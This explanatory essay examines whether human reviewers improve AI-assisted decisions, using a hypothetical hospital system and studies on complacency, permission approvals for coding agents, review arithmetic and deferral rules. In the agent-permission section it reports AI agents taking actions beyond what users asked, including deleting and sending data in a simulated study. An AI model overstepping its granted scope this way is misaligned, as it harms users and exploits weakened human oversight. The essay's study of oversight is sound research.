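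A doctor could make the same mistake without any of these biases, just by trusting her own judgement whenever it differs from DocBot's. Suppose that for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to operate, DocBot is right 95 per cent of the time, she is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 23 per cent of cases, and DocBot is right in about five out of six of those. If DocBot were also right only 80 per cent of the time, she would be right in half of their disagreements. As DocBot improves, the doctor is wrong in a larger share of the cases where they disagree.

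She needs a way to recognise the one case in six where she is right. That may become harder as AI advances, since In-Mind's article on the two hospitals reports that people then have more trouble telling accurate output from inaccurate output.

The same doctor can therefore be complacent and overrule DocBot needlessly in a single afternoon. She might skim a familiar-looking plan and miss a wrong dose, then replace a sound plan because it differs from her usual practice. Telling her to trust DocBot more would make the second mistake less likely but the first more likely, and telling her to trust it less would do the opposite.

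### Successes that nobody tested

Guo and Yang's model assumes that people learn immediately whether each output was right, but a doctor often doesn't. If she approves a wrong plan and the patient recovers slowly, she may blame the illness. If another hospital treats the complications, she may never hear of them.

Her trust then depends on how she counts the plans she has not checked. Suppose DocBot is right 95 per cent of the time, and the doctor checks a random one in five plans and finds every error in those. If she ignores the unchecked plans, her trust still settles at 0.79 with the weights used earlier, but it takes longer to get there. If she instead counts every plan that causes no visible trouble as a success, she sees a failure in only 1 per cent of cases, and her trust settles at 0.95, the level that would be right for a system with one-fifth as many errors.

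This can become self-reinforcing. As her trust rises, she checks fewer plans, finds fewer errors and sees more apparent successes, which raise her trust further even if DocBot has become no more reliable. The process can continue for a long time without harm, because most unchecked plans are right, and then end with an error that a routine check would have caught.

Her error log cannot correct this, because it contains only the errors she found. To learn DocBot's real error rate, BetterTogether would need someone else to check a random sample of approved plans, including those that caused no complaint.

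### What happens over months of use

Few trials have followed people long enough to observe how their behaviour changes with repeated use, or been designed to measure it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They proposed splitting the total effect of an aid into an "immediate effect", which is the change when a person first uses it, and a "habituation effect", which is the further change that comes from having used it before. If DocBot prevented five harmful plans in every hundred at first, but only two once people were used to it, the habituation effect would be a loss of three, which a one-day trial would miss. They also proposed a "skilling effect", which compares how people perform when they lose the aid after a period of use with how people perform who never had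 it. Measuring this would test Bainbridge's concern about lost skills.

Measuring all of these effects requires a trial in which some doctors always have the aid, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. Wang and Baiocchi set out such a design but tested it only in simulations, so their paper does not show how large the effects are in practice.

Software development provides some of the best records of repeated checking, because programmers review one another's proposed changes on public websites. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Each of the 400 reviewers had judged at least ten changes proposed by these agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average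 number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last.

In January 2025 the reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' proposals and 37.8 per cent of those written by people. By June they approved the agents' proposals about 10 percentage points more often than the human ones, so they were not simply becoming more lenient. The size of the agents' proposals had also not changed much.

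Yu and colleagues thought the fall in comments suggested habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would still inspect it as thoroughly. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults, and developers updated the agents during the period. The researchers did not measure the code's quality directly and acknowledged that they could not rule out an improvement. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects longer queues and is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

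### Approving what an AI agent does

AI coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. A busy user may get hundreds of these requests in a session, which is an unusually large amount of repeated checking.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. About a fifth approved requests by default, and just under half believed they read them carefully. These are self-reports, so the true level of care may be lower.

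However, their inattention was selective. Around three-quarters checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This is a reasonable use of limited attention if users can tell which requests are dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes one they could easily misjudge. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of 290 reports about agents and files, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

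Anthropic has replaced most permission requests in its programming agent, Claude Code, with automated checks. When it made the change, it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The rejections show that users do object to some plans, although they may do so because they want something different, not because the plan is unsafe.

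Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. Even so, the direction of the result fits the laboratory research on complacency, and the decline happened within one session instead of over months.

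Experience can also change how people check a system's work, moving them from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder reported that new Claude Code users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. According to the text of Anthropic's study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

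Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these interruptions as a response to something unusual in the agent's work, which would suggest that users are still paying attention. But users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while those who don't have to interrupt it, so the higher rate may partly reflect this difference. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions each group prevented.

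### Remedies that researchers have tested

One response to too many approval requests is to send fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

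The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who set rules than among those asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They often approved the requests that followed, including 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Reducing the number of requests did not, by itself, make people examine the remaining ones more critically.

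Another option is to show people the outcomes, which tells them what they miss when they don't check. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, however, this increased people's reliance on the AI more than their accuracy. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) gave 167 people 30 practice rounds of predicting school pupils' grades, and showed them the correct grade and the AI's prediction after each round. In the test that followed, advice from a good AI significantly reduced people's errors, while advice from a poor one did not. The practice had not made them better at predicting grades themselves. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so it does not show that practice taught people how far to trust each AI.

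Whether a warning helps can depend on what it is about. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, decision-makers who received information about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those reminded of their own responsibility did not.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants operate a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced occasional failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnoses, but still did not check everything they should have. Some participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least.

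In the Beta model, this might work because a failure in training adds to β before the doctor starts treating patients. With the weights used earlier, 20 successes would then bring her trust to 0.78 instead of 0.95, and she would have more reason to keep checking. The effect would fade as successes accumulated, so a hospital might have to repeat the training.

Parasuraman and Manzey were less optimistic, concluding in their review that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if training makes people check more, but still not enough. A doctor taught only that DocBot can fail may also start to overrule its good plans. Training on the kinds of case where it fails would give her a better idea of which plans to check.

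## Whether human review makes decisions more accurate

A doctor who reviews DocBot's treatment plans can correct wrong plans but can also introduce errors into correct ones. BetterTogether's patients get better plans than AutoMedica's only if she corrects more plans than she spoils, which depends partly on how many of DocBot's plans are wrong.

### When review adds accuracy

Let a be the share of DocBot's plans that are right. The doctor's detection rate, d, is the share of wrong plans that she catches and corrects. Her false override rate, f, is the share of right plans that she changes for the worse. After her review, the right plans are those DocBot got right and she left alone, plus those DocBot got wrong and she corrected:

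accuracy with review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Subtracting a gives the change that her review makes, which is (1 − a)d − af. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

d / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right plans for every wrong one, which is 9 when DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time and 99 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. In the second case, review makes decisions more accurate only if the doctor is more than 99 times as likely to correct a given wrong plan as to spoil a given right one.

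Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong plans (d = 0.5) and makes one in 20 of the right plans wrong (f = 0.05), so d/f is 10.

| Per 1,000 plans | DocBot right 90% of the time | DocBot right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans she corrects | 50 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| Right plans she spoils | 45 of 900 | 49.5 of 990 |
| Accuracy with review | 90.5% | 94.55% |

The same doctor, equally careful in both cases, raises the weaker system's accuracy by half a percentage point and lowers the stronger one's by almost four and a half points. Her review stops helping once DocBot is right about 91 per cent of the time. If DocBot is right 99 per cent of the time, even a doctor who corrects every wrong plan will lower accuracy if she spoils more than about one in 99 of the right ones.

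The example also holds d constant, which favors human review because people tend to check less closely as a system becomes more reliable. d and f are hard to improve separately, since telling doctors to be more suspicious would probably raise both.

### When some errors matter more than others

Plain accuracy counts a fatal dose and a needless switch to a slightly less effective drug as one error each. To allow for the difference, let W be the average harm from a wrong plan that the doctor would have corrected, and S the average harm from a right plan that she spoils. Review then reduces harm if

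d / f > (a / (1 − a)) × (S / W)

With DocBot at 99 per cent and the doctor's ratio still at 10, review reduces harm if DocBot's errors are at least ten times as harmful as hers. If they are 20 times as harmful, the ten wrong plans in every thousand cause 200 units of harm without review. With review, five of them remain and cause 100 units, and the 49.5 plans the doctor spoils add 49.5. Total harm falls by about a quarter, even though accuracy drops from 99 to 94.55 per cent. A hospital could reasonably choose review in this case if it also considers it worth the doctor's time.

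The weighted rule assumes that she catches dangerous errors at least as often as trivial ones. She could have a detection rate of 50 per cent while correcting every misspelt drug name and missing every overdose, so a hospital would need to know her detection rate, d, for the most dangerous errors.

### Knowing when to disagree

The In-Mind article gives accuracy figures of 90 per cent for DocBot and 80 per cent for the doctor. If the diagnosis is yes-or-no and their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 cases out of 100. DocBot is right in 18 of these, or 69 per cent, and the doctor in the other eight.

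Accuracy stays at DocBot's 90 per cent if the doctor always gives way, and falls to 80 per cent if she always insists on her own answer. To do better than DocBot, she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to insist when she is right as when she is wrong, because she is wrong in 18 disagreements for every eight in which she is right.

| Insists when she is right | Insists when she is wrong | Final accuracy |
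|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 98.0% |

The last row shows that a doctor who is less accurate than DocBot could in principle remove four-fifths of its errors, because she knows the answer in most of the cases it gets wrong. But she would need to recognise those cases, and the second row shows that doing so somewhat better than chance is not enough.

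The value of review also depends on how independent the doctor's errors are from DocBot's. If DocBot failed only on cases that the doctor would also get wrong, they would disagree in just ten cases out of 100. DocBot would be right in all ten, so overruling it could only add errors. A doctor who reads DocBot's answer before forming her own may come closer to this situation, because she is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

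### What happens on average

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as BetterTogether's doctors do.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is a small difference by convention. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

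Supporters and critics of human review can therefore both cite the same experiments. A hospital whose doctors have always worked alone can expect DocBot to make them more accurate. But that doesn't show whether the doctors make DocBot more accurate, which is what a patient choosing between BetterTogether and AutoMedica needs to know.

The average also combines two very different results. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better. One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. At classifying birds, it was 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

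If an AI is right 73 per cent of the time, human review makes decisions more accurate only when the share of the AI's wrong answers that reviewers correct is more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they wrongly overturn. People met this condition when classifying images of birds but not when detecting fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, review helps most where the AI is weakest, and it will become less valuable in any field where AI overtakes its reviewers.

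The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options. They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, although the gain of 0.19 standard deviations was not statistically significant by itself. A treatment plan has elements of both. A doctor creates something when she uses DocBot's draft as material for her own plan, but she chooses between fixed options when she approves or rejects the draft.

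These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This estimated shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differed, so it doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

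In the second analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The analysis is mainly useful for showing that the earlier pattern did not depend on older models.

### People who could adjust the advice

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tracked individual corrections, which can show what reviewers did wrong when an average over many experiments does not. In their online experiment, 292 people in Switzerland predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants used nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, and earned more for accurate predictions.

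Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or another person before each of four blocks of five pupils. They knew both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 places on average, and the two recommendations for each pupil never differed by more than two places. The recommendation automatically became the prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it first.

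Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time even when they could not change anything. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points and increased participants' confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 on a scale of 100.

But participants' predictions were slightly worse when they could change the recommendation, with an average error of 18.0 places, compared with 17.4 when they had to accept it. They altered 63 per cent of recommendations but did not focus on the least accurate ones. They adjusted 64 per cent of the better recommendations and 60 per cent of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 places off. When they did make adjustments, they moved the better ones by 11.3 places on average and the worst by 9.6.

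Participants were least likely to act on the errors with the largest W in the weighted rule. This is the most worrying result for a hospital that relies on its doctors to stop serious AI errors.

However, the experiment was a hard test of review. Participants had the same nine facts about each pupil as the algorithm. The worst recommendations were for pupils who had done much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and participants could not have identified these pupils from their profiles. A doctor, by contrast, can examine the patient, ask a question or order another test. The participants' average age was 24, and 54 per cent were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. They were not experts on American schools, and they never learned how accurate their predictions had been. Sele and Chugunova accepted that expertise and better information might change the result.

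Their finding is therefore strongest for reviewers who have no information beyond what the system uses. An official who checks a benefit claim by rereading the form the software has already processed is in roughly that position.

### Whether judging first protects the reviewer

One common proposal is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this by asking people to judge whether defendants were guilty. In the first experiment, 150 participants from Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements and received a fictitious AI's assessment of each. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their own verdict before seeing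 the assessment.

In the third case, where the assessment was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing it reached the right verdict, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first. So far, the result supports the proposal.

The group that had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. At this step, 43.2 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the group that had seen the assessment from the start. The difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 260 people and nine clearer cases produced the same pattern. People who judged first gave better initial answers, but many did not keep them after seeing the wrong assessment.

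Few participants accepted the wrong advice outright (25 of 150 in the first experiment). Another 58 gave the right answer, and the remaining 67 chose "medium" when the evidence pointed clearly to a high or low probability of guilt. These 67 noticed that something was wrong but did not correct it. Their answers are failures under the definition of d, but an overseer who only counted how often reviewers changed the AI's assessment would record them as successes.

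Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found a small lasting benefit from making a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. They asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant gave a probability for 40 real cases. A perfect prediction scored 1, and confident wrong answers lowered the score most.

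| Who made the prediction | Score, release before trial | Score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw it, and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate group, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm. Their first predictions were also better than those of people who never saw the algorithm's, which suggests that they had learned from its answers to earlier cases.

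The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Green and Chen averaged over all cases, and their algorithm was usually more accurate than the participants. Participants who moved towards its answers would therefore tend to score better, even if they also adopted its mistakes. Agudo and colleagues looked separately at the cases with wrong advice, which human review is supposed to catch.

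Green and Chen's other results suggest that their participants were poor safeguards too. Participants could not reliably tell how accurate they or the algorithm were in any of the conditions, and in general they did not rely on the algorithm more when its predictions were better. Learning the outcomes made matters worse, perhaps because each outcome was either yes or no. Many people gave more extreme predictions after seeing the first one.

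When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than participants would have on their own, they raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants. This gap was smallest among participants who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. An improvement in average accuracy can therefore hide mistakes that fall mainly on one group.

All the participants in these two studies were lay people. Judges and doctors have training and a professional duty, and they face consequences that paid online participants do not, so studies of professionals at work are an important check on these results.

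### Child-welfare staff who caught a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to study how professionals respond to incorrect risk scores. Staff there take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. For some of the highest scores, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs to the scores.

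De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those that staff had seen. Staff treated families with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the score blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.

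The investigations suggest that staff had good reason. Among the investigated calls in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. They noticed a difference but still followed most of the mistaken flags. Some of those calls may have deserved investigation anyway, since the score was only one factor staff had to consider.

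De-Arteaga and colleagues thought two things probably helped. Staff heard the call and could open the original records, so they could still get the facts despite the fault in the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. A recruit who had never worked without a score might do less well, which should concern any employer who expects always to have experienced reviewers.

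The study examined decisions staff had already made, so it can't establish which feature mattered. It also treated the score the software would have calculated without the fault as correct, though that score could still be wrong about a family. Most of the errors were small. The study is still better evidence about real work than the laboratory studies, because the staff were handling real allegations and did not know that anyone would later test them on the fault.

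### Judges who did better than the software

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,891 court cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. A risk assessment recommends one or the other based on the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. Judges received the recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided without it in the rest.

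Judges who did not see the software's recommendation made the same choice as the software in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for judges who saw it. Imai and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions from seeing the recommendation, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

Comparing the judges with the software alone is harder, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the range of results that the missing outcomes could have produced. They concluded that the software alone would have performed worse than the judges, whether or not the judges had its help.

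How much better the judges were than the software depends on the weight given to each kind of error. A false positive is requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and a false negative is releasing someone who then commits a crime. The software recommended bail more often than the judges required it, and its false positives fell more heavily on non-white people. The more harm one attributes to unnecessary bail, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to a judge. The evidence is less clear for someone who cares almost only about preventing crime. Accuracy figures can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much each kind of error matters.

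The trial supports keeping a human in the decision but gives little support for adding the AI. It also fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add most when they outperform the system. The software used only the person's age and record. A judge might also have a police officer's account of the arrest, or hear from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

In both Allegheny and Dane County, the people deciding had information that the software lacked. This could explain why they did better than Sele and Chugunova's participants, who had no such information and did not make decisions more accurate. The studies differ in many other ways, but the explanation agrees with the arithmetic. Separate information makes a reviewer's errors more independent of the system's and gives her a reason to hold to her own judgment in particular cases. Feeding the police report into the software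 as well might improve the software but make the judge's review less useful, because the judge could lose this advantage.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation might help a reviewer who can't tell which outputs are wrong. For example, DocBot could list the test results behind a plan, and the doctor might notice that one of them belonged to another patient.

There is limited evidence that explanations help people find an AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw which facts had raised or lowered a prediction did no better than those who saw only the prediction. *AutoAnalysis* reports larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. However, explanations would produce the same gain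 if they made people follow a more accurate AI more often, even without helping them find errors.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and offers a possible reason for the mixed results. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people received explanations and also learned the outcomes, but to fall short when they received only explanations. Explanations may sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong until reviewers have seen which kinds go with errors. The reanalysis compared different studies, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Another reason for caution is that Green and Chen's participants did worse after learning outcomes, although those participants received no explanations.

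Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole, using altered records of real defendants. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart.

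| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct among decisions to deny parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Ease-of-use score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Overall accuracy did not change. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had balanced the recommendations to contain no information about who would reoffend and generated the charts at random. The study could not test whether an explanation helps people find an AI's errors. Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer, because the gap between Black and white candidates was much smaller than when people decided alone.

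A simpler explanation is the number of decisions. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so chance alone produces a gap, which is larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60 per cent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps are no larger than these. The researchers reported that a simulation before the study had found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the observed gaps are close enough to those expected by chance that the charts may not have affected bias at all.

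The improvement in decisions to deny parole is open to similar doubt. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if 60 per cent of all decisions were correct, more than half of the denials must have been correct. The average share of correct denials per person could be as low as 45 per cent only because some people denied parole very few times. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would show whether any improvement remains. The clearest drawback was that people found the system harder to use with the chart.

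For now, a hospital has more reason to give its reviewers the original records than an explanation of the model's reasoning. The Allegheny staff had no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought an explanation might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged staff from looking at the records themselves.

### The gap between trust and protection

People can value a reviewer without knowing whether she improves the decisions. Bracic and colleagues' participants preferred visits with a clinician, although the description left out what she would check. Sele and Chugunova's participants used the algorithm more and felt more confident when they could adjust it, but their predictions were less accurate. When asked at the end how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

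The same gap between trust and accuracy appears when the doctor forms her own view first. Schaffernak's participants trusted a diagnosis more if the doctor had looked at the images before seeing the AI's suggestion. But Agudo and colleagues found that once people had seen wrong advice, those who had judged first were no longer significantly more accurate than those who had not. A hospital that adopted this routine might gain its patients' trust immediately but get very little protection against DocBot's errors.

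Patients can also keep trusting a review that no longer protects them, even when the routine stays the same. If DocBot's accuracy improves from 90 to 99 per cent while the doctor's d and f stay at 0.5 and 0.05, her review goes from adding half a percentage point of accuracy to removing almost four and a half. Patients would see the same doctor signing the same forms, so they would have no reason to trust the review less. Nobody would notice the problem from the hospital's results either, because the plans would have become more accurate overall.

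The hospital could also detect this problem through the random checks that would measure DocBot's real error rate, if independent specialists judged each sampled plan before and after the doctor's review. Estimating f would be fairly easy because most plans are right, but estimating d gets harder as DocBot improves and fewer plans are wrong. At 99 per cent accuracy, a sample of 1,000 plans would contain about ten wrong ones. If the doctor had corrected five of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 19 and 81 per cent. The hospital would need to check several thousand plans, or test the doctor on fictional cases with planted errors, to find out whether the review its patients value is protecting them.

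## How to decide which cases need a human

BetterTogether's doctors review every plan DocBot produces. The hospital could instead let DocBot decide some cases and pass the rest to a doctor under a stated rule. Researchers call this deferral. Doctors would have more time for each case they reviewed, and there would be fewer false overrides in the accuracy formula because doctors couldn't override plans they never saw. But the hospital would have to choose which cases doctors review before anyone knew which plans were wrong.

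### Routing by confidence

Many models can attach a confidence, c, to each answer, which is their estimate of the probability that the answer is right. C. K. Chow worked out how to use such estimates in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine that recognises characters can either name a character or reject it and leave it for someone else. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs t, the machine should reject a character whenever

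1 − c > t

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same fixed cost. In a hospital, a rejected case goes to a doctor, who takes time over it and may still get it wrong. Let h be the doctor's error rate on such cases, and k the cost of her review in units of one error, so that k = 0.02 means 50 reviews cost as much as one error. DocBot should then defer when

1 − c > h + k

Suppose h is 0.08 and k is 0.02, so t is 0.10. DocBot has a 15 per cent chance of error on a case at 0.85 confidence, so that case goes to the doctor. It has a 3 per cent chance of error on a case at 0.97, so that case stays with DocBot. A manager who counted only the cost of review, k, would set t at 0.02 and send the second case to the doctor too, raising the chance of error from 3 to 8 per cent.

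The rule works only if DocBot's confidence is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a confidence of 0.97, it is right in about 97 of every 100 cases. If it is right in only 80 of them, the rule will send none of the 100 to the doctor when it should send them all. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, though a simple adjustment corrected much of the problem. A hospital would have to check the adjustment on its own patients, and again after each update.

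The rule can also fail when DocBot's confidence is accurate, because cases that are hard for DocBot may be even harder for the doctor. Her error rate of 0.08 is an average, so it may not hold for a particular kind of case.

| Case | DocBot's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error, plus review cost | Who should decide | Who decides if h is fixed at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 0.15 | 0.25 + 0.02 | DocBot | Doctor |
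| Clear scan, but the patient has an old injury that the doctor can ask about | 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.02 | Doctor | DocBot |
| Clear scan, ordinary history | 0.03 | 0.08 + 0.02 | DocBot | DocBot |

### Learning when to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) addressed this second problem in *Predict Responsibly*. They trained a model on the quality of the final decision, counting the model's error when it answered and the human's error when it deferred. A model trained this way learns to handle the blurred scans itself and pass the patient with the old injury to a human. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the approach could make the combined system more accurate and less biased, even when the simulated humans were biased.

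Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "defer" as one more answer the model could give. Training rewards the model for the correct answer, and also for "defer" on cases the human expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible rule when review carries no penalty, which is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

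Both methods need a record of what humans decided on many cases, along with the correct answers. BetterTogether might have such a record for its current doctors, but it would be less useful if several of them left. The doctors' error rate may also change once the rule is in use, because they will see mostly difficult cases and few ordinary ones to compare them with.

### Two tests in medicine

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described CoDoC, a system that decides when to defer to clinicians instead of using a diagnostic model's result, in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. Developed by researchers at Google and their colleagues, CoDoC needs no access to the patient's scan and no change to the model. It uses past cases with a known model confidence score, clinicians' opinion and true diagnosis to estimate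 whether the model or the clinicians did better at each level of the score. It can work with a miscalibrated model because it relies on how often the model was right at a score of 0.97, for example, and doesn't assume that the score is an accurate probability.

On breast-screening scans from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. For tuberculosis, the benefit depended on the AI model, and CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial systems.

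These were calculations on old scans that clinicians had already read. They assume that a radiologist who receives only deferred scans will read them as she did when they were mixed with easy ones. A trial in a working screening programme avoids this assumption.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place within Sweden's national breast-screening programme and involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists in this group could also see where the system had marked suspicious areas.

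The score measures how likely a scan is to show cancer, not how confident the system is, and a score of 10 means cancer is relatively likely. In MASAI, extra attention went to the scans where a careless reading could do the most harm.

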